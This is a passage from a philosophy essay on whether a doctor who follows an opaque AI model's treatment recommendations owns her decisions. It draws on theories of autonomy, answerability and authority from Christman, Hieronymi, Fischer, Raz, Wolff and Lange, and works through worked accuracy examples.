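A doctor who follows the model in every case and never forms a view of her own resembles the Deferential Wife. On a content-neutral theory, she may own those decisions if she adopted the arrangement in the right way. A strong substantive theorist could deny this, but would have to deny it for a transparent model too, because the objection is to her deference, not the model's opacity. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a similar case, Theodore, who always accepts his AI adviser's moral advice without hesitation. One defence of Theodore is that he uses the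 device so constantly that it has become part of his mind, so he is not deferring to anything outside himself when he follows it. Even if that is right, the historical question remains, because Beth's new values were also part of her mind.

### Would she accept it if she knew?

Christman wrote his 2009 conditions for basic commitments, so applying them to a single recommendation extends his theory. He already allowed in 1993 that a person can be autonomous relative to many kinds of mental state. The relevant one here is the doctor's intention to treat this patient. The historical question is whether the doctor would still accept the recommendation if she learned how it was produced.

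On Christman's account, whether a doctor's decision to follow an opaque model is her own depends on how much she learns about the decision's history. She already knows that she intends to treat because a model with a good record recommended it, and this does not bother her. Christman requires the history to be "adequately described", but does not specify how much detail that takes. A sensible rule is that the description is adequate when no further detail would change her mind. By that rule, it must include the factors behind the recommendation, because she would change her mind if she learned that missed appointments had counted against a patient.

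Some decisions would survive such a discovery. Brown, who described Farah's mistaken inference from her feed, also imagines Hao, a married bisexual man whose feed is full of LGBTQ+ content. Hao infers that he behaves like other members of that community and decides to explore his bisexuality. The feed might instead reflect where he lives, the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. But Hao already knew that he was bisexual and used the feed mainly as a prompt for reflection, so he might well stand by his decision. Farah, by contrast, might abandon her plan to see less of her relatives. Neither can find out why the system showed them what it did. *Recommended Selves* adds that users of opaque systems tend to invent their own explanations, which are often wrong.

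When a recommendation comes from a large learned model, it may be true that the doctor would reject it if she knew its grounds, even though nobody can discover this. Similarly, a letter lost in the post might have changed someone's mind, although nobody will ever read it.

Sometimes there may be no true answer. Christman concedes in *Defending Historical Autonomy* that accidental factors could affect what a person would do in the imagined situation. The doctor might accept the model's grounds if a trusted colleague explained them, but not if she read about them at four in the morning. In 2009 he required sustained reflection in a variety of conditions, which removes some of this arbitrariness.

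Quante raises the harder question of whose standards apply in the imagined reflection. With her present knowledge, the doctor could not judge a ground such as the unfamiliar protein ratio. If we imagine her with enough biochemistry to judge it, she may reach a definite verdict, but it is a better-informed person's verdict and does not obviously settle what belongs to the doctor as she is.

### The true answer or the ability to ask

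Suppose two equally careful doctors use different models, each with a 90% success rate, and each model returns "treat" for a similar patient. The benign model's output depends on lactate and blood pressure, while the harmful model's depends partly on whether the patient kept appointments. Both doctors would approve of the benign grounds and reject the harmful ones, but neither can find out which model she has.

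If ownership depends on the true answer to the historical question, only the doctor with the benign model owns her decision. Christman's wording favours this reading, since his conditions concern how a person would react, not whether she can find out. On this reading, as on the amended version of Frankfurt's test, ownership does not require evaluative access, which contradicts the strong thesis.

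The obvious objection is that ownership becomes a matter of luck. If the developers retrained the harmful model overnight without the appointments, the doctor's next decision would be her own, though nothing about her had changed. A defender can reply that the woman who sold her house may never learn about the hypnotist, and we don't think her ignorance makes the sale hers. People can be wrong about whether a friend is sincere, and perhaps they can also be wrong about whether a decision is their own.

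The true answer might also differ from patient to patient. Suppose that attendance changes the harmful model's output for five patients in every hundred. If ownership depends on whether a ground she rejects made a difference, she owns only the other 95 decisions, and she cannot tell which those are. If she would disown any recommendation from a model that counts attendance at all, she owns none of them.

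On the other reading, ownership depends on whether she can ask the historical question. This fits a change in Dworkin's own view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he stopped requiring that a person identify with her desires and instead required that she be able to ask whether she does. But any reflective doctor can ask what a model's output depended on. If being able to ask is enough, both doctors own their decisions, and the harmful grounds make no difference. If she must also be able to get an answer, neither doctor owns her decision, even though one of them is following exactly the considerations she would have chosen. This stricter requirement is the strong thesis, or very close to it, and it would also disqualify many ordinary choices.

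Still, treating the two doctors alike is partly right, since they are alike in everything they can see or control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a theory of autonomy partly by how well it connects with judgements about responsibility and paternalism. A hospital board deciding whether to respect a doctor's judgement cannot use a fact that nobody can know. The true answer seems to matter more for authenticity, because the harmful model leads the doctor to act against her values even if nobody notices. The ability to ask has more to do with competence.

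*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) argues that theories like those of Frankfurt, Dworkin, Christman and Mele have trouble explaining how people attribute autonomy to one another in practice. Quante proposes that we presume a person autonomous until someone has a definite reason for doubt. On that approach, both doctors own their decisions for now. If an audit finds that a similar model takes attendance into account, both face a challenge, but they can start to answer it without understanding the whole model. The hospital can rerun a patient's record with the missed appointments removed and see whether the output changes. This test is imperfect, because somebody has to think of appointments first, and other entries, such as postcode, may carry the same information. A more general worry is that opacity can hide reasons for doubt, so that the presumption protects the harmful model for as long as nobody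 can see inside it.

### Who is in a position to ask

Relational theorists emphasise that people acquire and use their capacity for autonomy among other people. In causal versions of this view, social conditions help or hinder the capacity. Diana Meyers, for instance, treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, which upbringing can strengthen or damage. A junior doctor who has seen her seniors question the software, and heard them admit when they were wrong to, is more likely to question it herself.

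On constitutive versions, social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana holds that to be autonomous, a person needs real power over the significant choices in her life, whatever her state of mind. A doctor who can reflect on the model's advice still lacks that power if the hospital disciplines anyone who departs from it. Rubel and colleagues want a theory of autonomy for algorithmic systems to include both psychological and social conditions. They describe Bari, a woman whose family expects her to cook, care for her relatives and obey her husband, but leaves her free to decide how. A hospital might likewise let doctors choose the dose and the timing but give them no real choice about whether to treat.

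The same conditions affect the patient. *A review of contemporary autonomy* describes autonomy in medicine as supported agency, which patients exercise through communication, trust and professional guidance. A doctor who does not know why the model returned "treat" has less guidance to give. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, adds that scheduling software designed to maximise the number of patients seen could push clinicians to spend less time on counselling, and so reduce patients' part in decisions about their care. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that if a chatbot's answer conceals which alternatives it considered, a patient who consults it directly remains formally free to choose but is less able to identify the reasonable options.

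None of this requires the doctor or the patient to actually ask anyone a question. Andrea Westlund ties autonomy more closely to other people, holding that a person's commitments are autonomous only if that person is answerable to others for them.

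## Theories that tie ownership to reasons and answerability

A person must be able to give reasons for a decision to answer for it. A doctor who cannot learn why a model recommended treatment may seem to lack the reasons for her own decision to treat. Theories that tie ownership to reasons are therefore the most likely to support the strong thesis. Whether they do depends partly on which question the doctor was settling when she decided to treat.

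### Settling a question

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, explains why nobody can believe something just because it would be useful. Suppose your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but because it has no bearing on whether he is, you can find it completely convincing and still think he did it. His wish for revenge and his access to the house are evidence of his guilt, and if you find that evidence convincing, you already believe he is guilty.

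We control our beliefs by settling questions about what is true, which Hieronymi calls evaluative control. We have managerial control over things like cars and coffee cups, which we act on until they are as we want them. People can manage their own beliefs too. For example, someone kept awake by worry about friends driving home through a storm can phone them so that she can sleep, but only what she hears on the phone can settle whether they are safe.

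Intentions work similarly, because settling the question of whether to do something in favor of doing it is intending to do it. A doctor who asks herself whether to treat a patient, and decides that the model's output and record are reason enough to do so, has exercised evaluative control over her intention. She didn't need to know the model's grounds. But suppose the hospital's software won't release the drug until she ticks a box stating that she is confident in the treatment. Wanting the drug released cannot make her confident. She can tick the box dishonestly or manage her belief by examining the patient or reading the validation study.

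A doctor at the end of a night shift, with forty alerts on the screen, may settle only whether to clear the next one. On Hieronymi's account, the question a person answers determines which attitude she forms, so this doctor forms an intention to clear an alert. The patient gets the drug as a result, although the doctor never settled whether he should have it.

Hieronymi also takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that we can ask anyone who acts intentionally why she did it, provided the question fits her intention. If we ask a man who is pumping water to a house why he is poisoning the guests, he can reject the question by saying he didn't know he was. A doctor using the model that favours patients who keep their appointments can likewise reject the question of why she favours them. She has to answer for treating this patient, but not for a preference she didn't know about.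 A defender of the strong thesis will reply that this is the problem, because the preference helped determine who got the drug and nobody ever settled whether it should.

### One mechanism or two?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza analyze control in terms of the process, or "mechanism", that leads to an action. Ordinary deliberation is one such mechanism. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, argues that responsibility requires guidance control rather than the ability to do otherwise. On his account, a person has guidance control when her action comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Hieronymi (2011), in *Making a Difference*, notes that people can have guidance control over their intentions as well as their actions, but only if the mechanism has the right sort of history.

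Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what makes a mechanism moderately reasons-responsive. We hold the mechanism fixed and imagine situations in which there is sufficient reason to act differently. The agent must recognise that reason in a range of these situations, at least some of the reasons she can recognise must be moral, and the range must form an understandable pattern. In at least one situation, she must act differently because of the reason. For example, someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket should be able to see that $5 million would be too much. If she would see this at $5 million but not at $6 million, and has no explanation that makes sense of the difference, she isn't responsible for buying the ticket.

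The mechanism probably passes if it is the doctor's own deliberation, with the model's output as one thing she considers. She would hold back if the patient had a known allergy or if the hospital announced that the software was faulty. But Babushkina describes AI as a sort of "epistemic plug" for human decision-making, which suggests a single mechanism that includes the model. This larger mechanism might respond to reasons better than the doctor does alone, since it reacts to changes in the blood that she would overlook. It might also behave like the ticket buyer, because the model might return "treat" for a patient of 61 and an otherwise identical patient of 63, but not for one of 62.

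The hospital could discover such an oddity by rerunning records, as it could with the missed appointments, but it is less clear who must be able to make sense of the pattern. If a statistician's ability to do so is enough, the doctor can have guidance control while knowing nothing about the model's grounds. If she must be able to make sense of it herself, the theory comes much closer to the strong thesis.

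The larger mechanism must also be hers. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. A person does this when she sees that her choices affect the world, accepts that she is a fair target for attitudes like resentment and gratitude, and bases this view of herself on evidence. She doesn't have to know how the mechanism works. If she did, hardly anyone could take responsibility even for their own decisions, because hardly anyone knows how their own brain works. A doctor who has seen her prescriptions help some patients and harm others, and who accepts that their families may blame her, could take responsibility for the combination of herself and the model.

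A doctor who takes responsibility for a decision mechanism that includes an opaque model might not be its only owner, since the model's developers could take responsibility for it too. If they retrain the model overnight, it is hard to say whether she has taken responsibility for the mechanism that operates the next morning. *Responsibility beyond Control*, which builds on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, distinguishes having responsibility for future outcomes from taking it. The doctor might take responsibility for the model's future performance before she has much control over it, and then press the hospital for an audit.

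The doctor might also refuse to accept any blame, on the ground that it belongs to the software company. On the original theory, this refusal could mean that the mechanism isn't hers. Fischer has since said he is willing to drop the condition that people must see themselves as fair targets of attitudes such as blame. Mele had described Phil, whom another philosopher persuades that nobody should direct such attitudes at him, but who otherwise seems fully responsible. Without that condition, the doctor cannot disown a decision simply by refusing the blame.

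Todd and Tognazzini think even guidance control is not enough for responsibility. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He sees everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see yours that way. His mechanism is generally responsive to reasons, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. As one remedy, they consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason for acting differently.

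This requirement is stricter, but it concerns the patient more than the model. Suppose the patient has a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous. If no available test would reveal it, the doctor could not have recognised the reason against treating, and it would be unfair to blame her. (Fischer would probably attribute this to her lack of knowledge, which he treats separately from control.) If a rash on the patient's arm reveals the condition, she could have recognised the reason by looking. The model's operative grounds might have prompted her to look, but she didn't need them. Wood and Rebera's operator likewise recognised the reason that mattered by watching the video.

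### The doctor's inference and the model's

A defender of the strong thesis could accept all this and still object that the doctor did not do the reasoning. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, uses "inference" to mean a psychological transition, such as moving from one belief to another. In his standard example, someone remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. One belief can also cause another without any reasoning, as when the thought of rain reminds someone of a holiday. Boghossian (2014) proposed the Taking Condition to distinguish inference from such cases. It requires a person who infers to regard her premises as supporting her conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason.

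The doctor does not meet this condition with respect to the route from the patient's results to "treat", because she doesn't know what the premises were. Whatever the model did, she did not infer "treat" from the lactate level. (The model may not have inferred anything either, since Boghossian is concerned with reasoning from beliefs, and it is doubtful that a neural network has any.)

She does infer for herself that treating him is probably right. Her premises are the model's record, its output for this patient, and the fact that she knows of nothing that sets him apart from the patients in the record. She understands these premises, takes them to support her conclusion, and knows roughly how strong the support is. So her decision rests on grounds she has and can evaluate, although they are not the model's grounds.

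Her grounds are cruder, however. The model may have returned "treat" for the man in bed four because of his lactate and for the woman in bed five because of her blood pressure, but the doctor's reasons for treating them are identical. She also relies on other people's work when she reads a laboratory report, but a lactate result tells her something about the patient's body that she can combine with what she sees at the bedside, while the model gives her only a conclusion.

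Some philosophers think the Taking Condition is too demanding. If regarding the premises as support is a further belief, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and so on without end. This problem goes back to Lewis Carroll. Boghossian himself describes quick inferences in which the conclusion seems to come automatically, with no sign that the thinker has considered what supports it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Wright (2012) would drop the condition, and supports this by comparing inference with rational action.

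If these critics are right, a doctor who has used the model for years might infer that she should treat a patient without first thinking about the model's record. It would then be harder to tell her inference from a habit. One sign of inference would be that she starts to hesitate when she learns that the model's accuracy has fallen to 60%, since a doctor acting from habit might carry on. But dropping the condition would not make the model's reasoning hers, because even unreflective inference has to start from premises the person holds, and she has never had the model's premises.

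### Is "the model is usually right" an answer?

According to *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024), Angela Smith thinks that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. On Smith's view, people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgements about what matters, including things they never chose. Her 2005 article *Responsibility for Attitudes* begins with her forgetting a close friend's birthday. She didn't decide to forget, but the friend could fairly ask her about it, because people tend to remember what they care about. Similarly, if it never occurred to a doctor to find out what the developers trained the model to achieve, a patient can still ask her why not.

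Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, extends answerability further. He thinks a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own must still answer to the parents, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has an obligation to guard against. The driver may simply answer that he took care and that what happened was beyond his control. Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, denies that the driver is answerable, because the child's death does not reflect his judgement. By Kiener's standard, a doctor whose patient dies from the drug is answerable no matter how opaque the model was. The family has a right to question her, but she could satisfy that right without having any reasons that make the decision her own.

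When the family questions her, she may reply that the model is usually right. This answer has much in its favor, since it is true, bears on whether to treat, and was the reason she acted on. The family can also challenge it by asking whether the developers tested the model on people over eighty. She can then look this up and either defend her reliance on the model or admit a mistake. Doctors give similar answers about textbooks.

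Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, are less satisfied with answers of this kind. They imagine an artist who uses AI to draw part of a robot and can explain the shading only by saying that the AI did it that way. People who work together often defer such questions to one another. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know why the captain wants it hauled, but the captain does. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI in this way because it isn't conscious. But consciousness seems irrelevant here. If an unconscious system accurately reported the actual grounds for its advice, the doctor could pass them on to the family, whereas a conscious colleague who had forgotten hers couldn't help. The doctor's difficulty is that there may be nobody who knows the grounds.

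Whether her answer is good enough depends on what the family wants to know. If they ask why she trusted the software, it is a good answer. If they ask why their father got the drug when the man in the next bed did not, she can only say that the model returned different outputs. If they ask why the chance of a cure was worth the side effects, she can't answer by citing the model's record. If the developers' weighting of benefits and harms produced the recommendation, and she doesn't know that weighting, she can't honestly present the decision as the result of her own weighting.

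This problem of hidden values is Zeiser's main concern. In his example, a recruiter called Susan wants gender balance and a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. She uses a program to recommend candidates without knowing how it weighs these things. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which occurs when a tool's built-in values strongly influence a decision and the decider has not endorsed them. Even if the program's values happen to match Susan's, Zeiser does not think the decision expresses her agency unless she has real insight into what those values are.

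Zeiser therefore rejects the idea, suggested by the amended version of Frankfurt's test, that a lucky match is enough. But insight into a tool's values is less than full evaluative access. Zeiser's main worry would largely disappear if the hospital's model came with a statement that it counts the benefit of a cure as four times the harm of the side effects, or if it let the doctor set that ratio. This would be true even if nobody could explain how the model estimated the chance of a cure. The worry would return if the estimates depended on a value judgement, such as what counts as a cure.

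### The agent who cannot answer for herself

In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), Andrea Westlund discusses a woman like Hill's Deferential Wife who cannot answer for her own deference. If a friend asks why her husband's wishes should settle what she does, she can only give his opinion about that as well. She may endorse her way of life wholeheartedly, as Frankfurt's theory requires, but she has no point of view of her own from which to defend it. Another woman might defer just as much out of religious conviction and be ready to explain and defend that conviction when questioned. Westlund's theory can count this second woman as autonomous because it does not exclude deference itself.

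A doctor who follows the model because it is usually right should expect the family to ask how she knows. If she cites a validation study, or patients whose progress she followed, she is answering for her deference. If all she can say is that the software labels its own recommendations "high confidence", she resembles the wife who has only her husband's opinion to offer. (Whether her deference is justified is a further question, which Joseph Raz's theory of authority addresses.)

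On Westlund's account, a person must be disposed to respond to such challenges, but nobody has to make them, and the person's reasons don't have to be good. So a doctor can pass the test while using an opaque model. She can also fail it while using a paper scorecard, if she could read every item but has never thought of questioning any. Westlund's theory gives the strong thesis little support, but it suggests a weaker condition, that a decider must be able to answer for relying on the model even if she can't explain its recommendation.

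### Huckleberry Finn

These views all give an important place to reasons a person could state if asked. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that people can act for good reasons they cannot state, and can deserve credit for it. Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is helping Jim escape from slavery but believes this is wrong because it amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. Huck resolves to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds he can't do it, lies to protect Jim, and afterwards thinks himself weak. Arpaly holds that Huck is better than he believes. During their time together he has come to see Jim as a person with hopes and fears much like his own, and this moves him even though he never puts it into words.

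Arpaly makes a similar point about rationality with the example of Emily, a student who believes she ought to finish her doctorate in chemistry. The doctorate makes her restless and unhappy, and eventually she leaves on what seems to be an impulse. If the impulse was a response to good evidence that the doctorate did not suit her, she acted more rationally than she thinks.

If Arpaly is right, people can act for a reason without having conscious access to it. An experienced nurse may call for help because a patient "looks wrong", responding to his colour and breathing in a way she couldn't describe. Her decision still seems to be her own. A theory that required people to be able to state their reasons would also rule out a great many ordinary choices as our own, if John Doris is right about how often we don't know what moves us.

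The same might be said of a doctor who follows an opaque model's advice. If the patient's lactate had been normal, the model would not have returned "treat" and she would not have treated him. Her action depends on his lactate, as Huck's depends on Jim's humanity, and neither she nor Huck can state the reason.

However, Huck's response to Jim influences much of what he does, including his apology after playing a cruel trick on Jim. The nurse's response to her patient leads her to stay near his bed and look at him again ten minutes later. By contrast, the lactate level affects the doctor only through the advice to "treat", so it does not prompt her to repeat the test or watch for the complications that a high level makes more likely. If Huck had kept quiet only because a friend who was usually right had told him to, the friend would deserve the credit for recognising Jim as a person, though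 Huck might deserve some for choosing his friends well.

Considering blame supports the same conclusion. On Arpaly's approach, people can act for bad reasons that they don't acknowledge, as when an interviewer turns down women while sincerely believing that he judges only on merit. If a model's grounds became the doctor's reasons whenever she followed it, a doctor using the appointments model would be rationing care in favour of reliable attenders, and would deserve blame for that attitude. But she doesn't have that attitude, so the model's bad grounds aren't her reasons, which means its good grounds aren't either. She may be careless if she never asked about the model, but that is a different fault.

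This could change if, after years of comparing the model's outputs with how her patients fared, a doctor began to notice what the model responds to and so became like the nurse. Even if the model became part of her mind, as in one defence of Theodore, it would have to give her more than a single word before its sensitivity to lactate could affect her other choices the way the nurse's perceptions affect the nurse's.

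Arpaly's argument helps the doctor more when applied to her reasons for trusting the model. She may have come to rely on it because of dozens of cases she only half remembers, and may be able to say only that it "seems sound". If her trust grew as the model proved right and would have shrunk if it had proved wrong, she trusts it for a good reason, even if she can't produce the figures.

### Reasons that fit a life

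Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, combines responsiveness to reasons with a condition on how a person's reasons fit together. Graff writes about social media and gives the example of Alice, who scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties and begins to feel dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two.

Graff first requires that a person be able to act for reasons that actually count in favour of what she does. She need not think them through at the time, but a line of reasoning from the reason to the decision must be "available, at least upon reflection". The nurse could meet this condition if she could work out on reflection what had worried her. People can be wrong about their reasons. Someone with toothache who visits a dentist, unaware that the dentist bribed her way through dental school, does not have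 the good reason she thinks she has. A doctor who trusts an invented success rate is in the same position. If the success rate is genuine, she has a good reason to follow the model, and a short line of reasoning leads from it to her decision. In this respect a medical model can be better than a social media feed. Graff complains that companies train feeds to increase clicks and time online, whether or not what users see gives them any reason to act, whereas developers can train a medical model on whether patients recovered.

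Graff's other condition is that a person's decisions cohere with her commitments and plans. Alice had meant to spend her evenings learning French. Going to a concert is fine, but if advertisements keep reaching her when she feels insecure, her evenings will gradually fill with things she has no lasting interest in. Knowing why she sees the advertisements might not prevent this. Graff imagines the site telling Alice that her activity suggests she would like more active evenings. She might agree, go out for a good reason, and still never learn French.

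Both conditions are matters of degree, and Graff applies them to the pattern of a person's choices over time. One opaque recommendation therefore makes little difference to a doctor's autonomy, though a few thousand might make a large difference. If the developers trained the model to shorten hospital stays, she may have a respectable reason for every early discharge, because the patient is stable and someone else needs the bed. Over a year, though, her practice could move far from her commitment to how patients live after they leave. She could discover this by finding out what happened to the people she sent home, without learning any of the model's operative grounds.

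## Deferring to people whose reasons one cannot follow

People relied on reasoning they couldn't check long before there were algorithms. Families leave their homes because meteorologists predict a hurricane, and a patient takes a drug because her doctor recommends it. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that the patient would need something like the doctor's training to follow the reasoning completely. Ross thinks laypeople act reasonably and ethically when they defer to experts, and offers their practice as a blueprint for using opaque AI. If that is right, a doctor who follows a model she can't understand is doing what her patients do when they follow her advice. But neither decision is necessarily autonomous, and Robert Paul Wolff thought the patient's was not.

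### Wolff on obedience

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. To obey someone is to do what they tell you because they tell you to. Autonomy is taking full responsibility for one's actions, which includes gaining knowledge, predicting outcomes, criticising principles and making the final decision. An autonomous person may listen to advice, but he must judge it himself before acting on it. Wolff thinks we may learn about our moral obligations only as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by hearing arguments and recognising that they are valid, and not as we learn from an explorer, whose reports of distant places we have to take on trust.

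Wolff, whose main conclusion is that no state has a right to its citizens' obedience, says that when he commits himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes, he forfeits his autonomy over his health. He remains responsible for what he does, because nobody can give up that responsibility. He thinks forfeiting autonomy in this way is reasonable, and wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. On his view, a person can make a sensible decision and be fully responsible for it without making it autonomously.

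Wolff also describes a passenger on a sinking ship where everyone else is obeying the captain. The passenger decides to do as the captain says because disobedience would cause confusion. Wolff denies that he is obeying, since he would do the same if another passenger had started giving orders and people had listened. A doctor who follows an opaque model seems to be like someone who trusts an explorer, but she can say that she is like this passenger. She follows the model because it is right nine times in ten, and she would follow a textbook with the same record.

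But Wolff's patient could also say that he trusts his doctor because of her record. One difference between him and the passenger is that the passenger can see for himself what is good about keeping order, but the patient can't see what is good about the drug. If this is why the patient forfeits his autonomy, the doctor forfeits hers too, and Wolff's view supports the strong thesis that ownership requires evaluative access. Another difference is that the patient commits in advance to taking whatever the doctor prescribes. If this is why he forfeits his autonomy, a doctor who considers each recommendation before accepting it can remain autonomous.

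### Raz's reply

The best-known reply to Wolff comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) compares the two positions. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that authorities can help people act on reasons they already have. It consists mainly of three theses.

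The dependence thesis holds that authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The board should have reached this rule by considering things that matter to the members, such as safety and the smooth running of the club.

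Under the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepts the first person's directives as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. For example, a yacht club's members should accept the board's rules if the marina runs better that way than if each member decides separately what to allow.

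According to the pre-emption thesis, as quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, a directive should "exclude and take the place of" some of one's other reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Raz compares this to a court's judgment, after which the parties may not reargue the case. A member who thinks slides are harmless fun may not count that in favour of inflating one, because the board has already considered it. The directive excludes only the reasons that the board was supposed to weigh, so the member may still throw a slide in to save someone from drowning if it is the nearest thing that floats.

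Raz holds, against Wolff, that someone who defers to a legitimate authority still follows her own reasons, and does so more reliably. She must be able to know that the authority is legitimate, since otherwise her obedience would be haphazard, but this requires her to judge the authority, not the grounds of each directive. Placani objects that meeting Raz's conditions shows only that it makes sense to act as if the authority were legitimate, not that it is. This objection matters for a state that claims a right to obedience, but less for a doctor, who only needs to know whether to act on the advice.

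Raz also sets an independence condition, under which one person has authority over another only in matters where it is more important to decide well than to decide for oneself. An agency might be better than you at choosing whom you should marry, but most people would think you should still choose. Placani adds that these two values may have no common measure, in which case a person may be unable to tell whether the condition is met.

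A model has no right to command anybody, so Raz's theses apply to it only by analogy, unless the hospital orders its doctors to follow it. The analogy is useful because a good record can show that the model meets one thesis without showing that it meets the other. If the model is right more often than the doctor, she complies better with her reasons by following it, as the normal justification thesis requires. But the dependence thesis requires the recommendations themselves to be based on her reasons, and the record doesn't show that they are. The model that favours patients who keep their appointments might be right 90% of the time and still base some of its recommendations on a consideration that is not a reason for the doctor.

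### When the doctor and the model disagree

Pre-emption requires an experienced doctor to set aside her own opinion of the patient, which is a lot to ask. The case for it rests on track records. Suppose the only question is whether to treat. The model answers correctly for 90% of patients and the doctor for 80%, and their errors are independent, so she is no more likely than usual to be wrong about the patients the model gets wrong. Out of 100 patients, on average, both would be right about 72, only the model about 18, only the doctor about 8, and neither about 2.

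| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 18 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 26 of the 100 patients. The model is right about 18 of them, or about 69%, and the doctor is right about the other 8. If she always follows the model, she makes the right decision for 90 patients. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she makes it for 85, and if she always trusts herself, for 80. To do better than always following the model, she has to know something about which patients it gets wrong.

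Now suppose she can see all of the model's grounds. If this leads her to overrule the model for six of the eight patients she is right about, and for three of the 18 it is right about, her accuracy rises to 93% (90 + 6 − 3). If she instead finds the grounds unconvincing for half of each group and overrules the model for those patients, it falls to 85% (90 + 4 − 9). She gains only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules the model, and without further information she would be right 31% of the time. Seeing the grounds therefore improves her accuracy only if it helps her pick out that 31%. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar protein ratio and can't tell whether it is a good reason gains nothing from it, and she will do worse if it makes her more willing to overrule the model.

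Other information can also help her find the exceptions. In the earlier example, the model was right about 95% of patients with healthy kidneys but only 70% of those with kidney disease. If the doctor is right about 80% of each group, she should follow the model for the 80 patients with healthy kidneys and trust herself about the other 20. She is then right about 92 of the 100 patients (76 + 16) without knowing why the model recommends what it does.

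The example assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the model's, which makes her judgment look like a better check on the model than it may be. If the developers trained the model on the decisions of doctors like her, the two will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they are both wrong about six patients instead of two, with the same overall accuracy as before. They now disagree about only 18 patients, and the model is right about 14 of them, or 78%. Her disagreement is then weaker evidence that the model is wrong, and her agreement is less reassuring.

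### Lange's total evidence view

Linda Zagzebski and others have extended Raz's idea of pre-emption from action to belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers applying it to AI systems that are more reliable than their users, so that a system's output would replace the user's own reasons. Lange rejects this, arguing that familiar objections to pre-emption become more serious when the authority is an opaque machine.

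Lange raises three objections to pre-emption, the replacement of one's own reasons with an authority's judgement. The first is that even good authorities miss things. A user impressed by a system's record may assume that it already accounts for everything she knows. The second is that people can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. A machine doesn't hesitate or contradict itself in ways that might warn them. The third is that pre-emption cuts people off from the basis of their own beliefs. A human expert can usually give a layperson some reasons to replace her own, but a doctor who drops her medical reasoning because a system's output is "treat" gets none.

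Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the user adds the output to her other reasons and gives it substantial weight. In the example above, the model's record gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer, and the doctor's gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. Together these make odds of 9 to 4, or a 69% chance that the model is right. On the total evidence view, she should therefore still follow the model, but with only 69% confidence. If its output replaced her own reasons entirely, she would remain 90% confident. With a risky drug, this difference could determine whether she orders another test first.

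Her own evidence is also stronger for some patients than for others. Suppose she feels 95% sure about one patient and is right 95% of the time when she feels that sure, and suppose the model is no more accurate than usual for such patients. The odds are now 19 to 9 in her favour, so she should overrule it. Pre-emption would stop her from doing so. Its defenders can reply that doctors who allow themselves exceptions will allow too many. That may be true, but it is a claim about how doctors behave and needs evidence.

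Lange says users should defer by default, without having to calculate odds. They should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. The last condition is the most likely to help the doctor find her 31%. If she sees a rash on the patient's arm and knows that the model uses only blood results, she has evidence that the model lacked.

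To apply this condition, she has to know something about the model, but a list of its inputs is often enough. She can't tell from the list whether the model gave proper weight to a lactate result it had. She would need the operative grounds for that. So on Lange's view, she has a reason to want evaluative access, but she can defer sensibly without it.

It also gives her a reason to keep forming her own opinion. Lange worries that specialists who always defer will lose their skills. In the example, if the doctor's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, she would disagree with the model about 42 patients in 100 and be right about only six of them. She would then have little to contribute when the model was wrong. Lange accepts that the account is demanding and that few current systems would easily qualify for this kind of deference, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

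### Conforming without understanding

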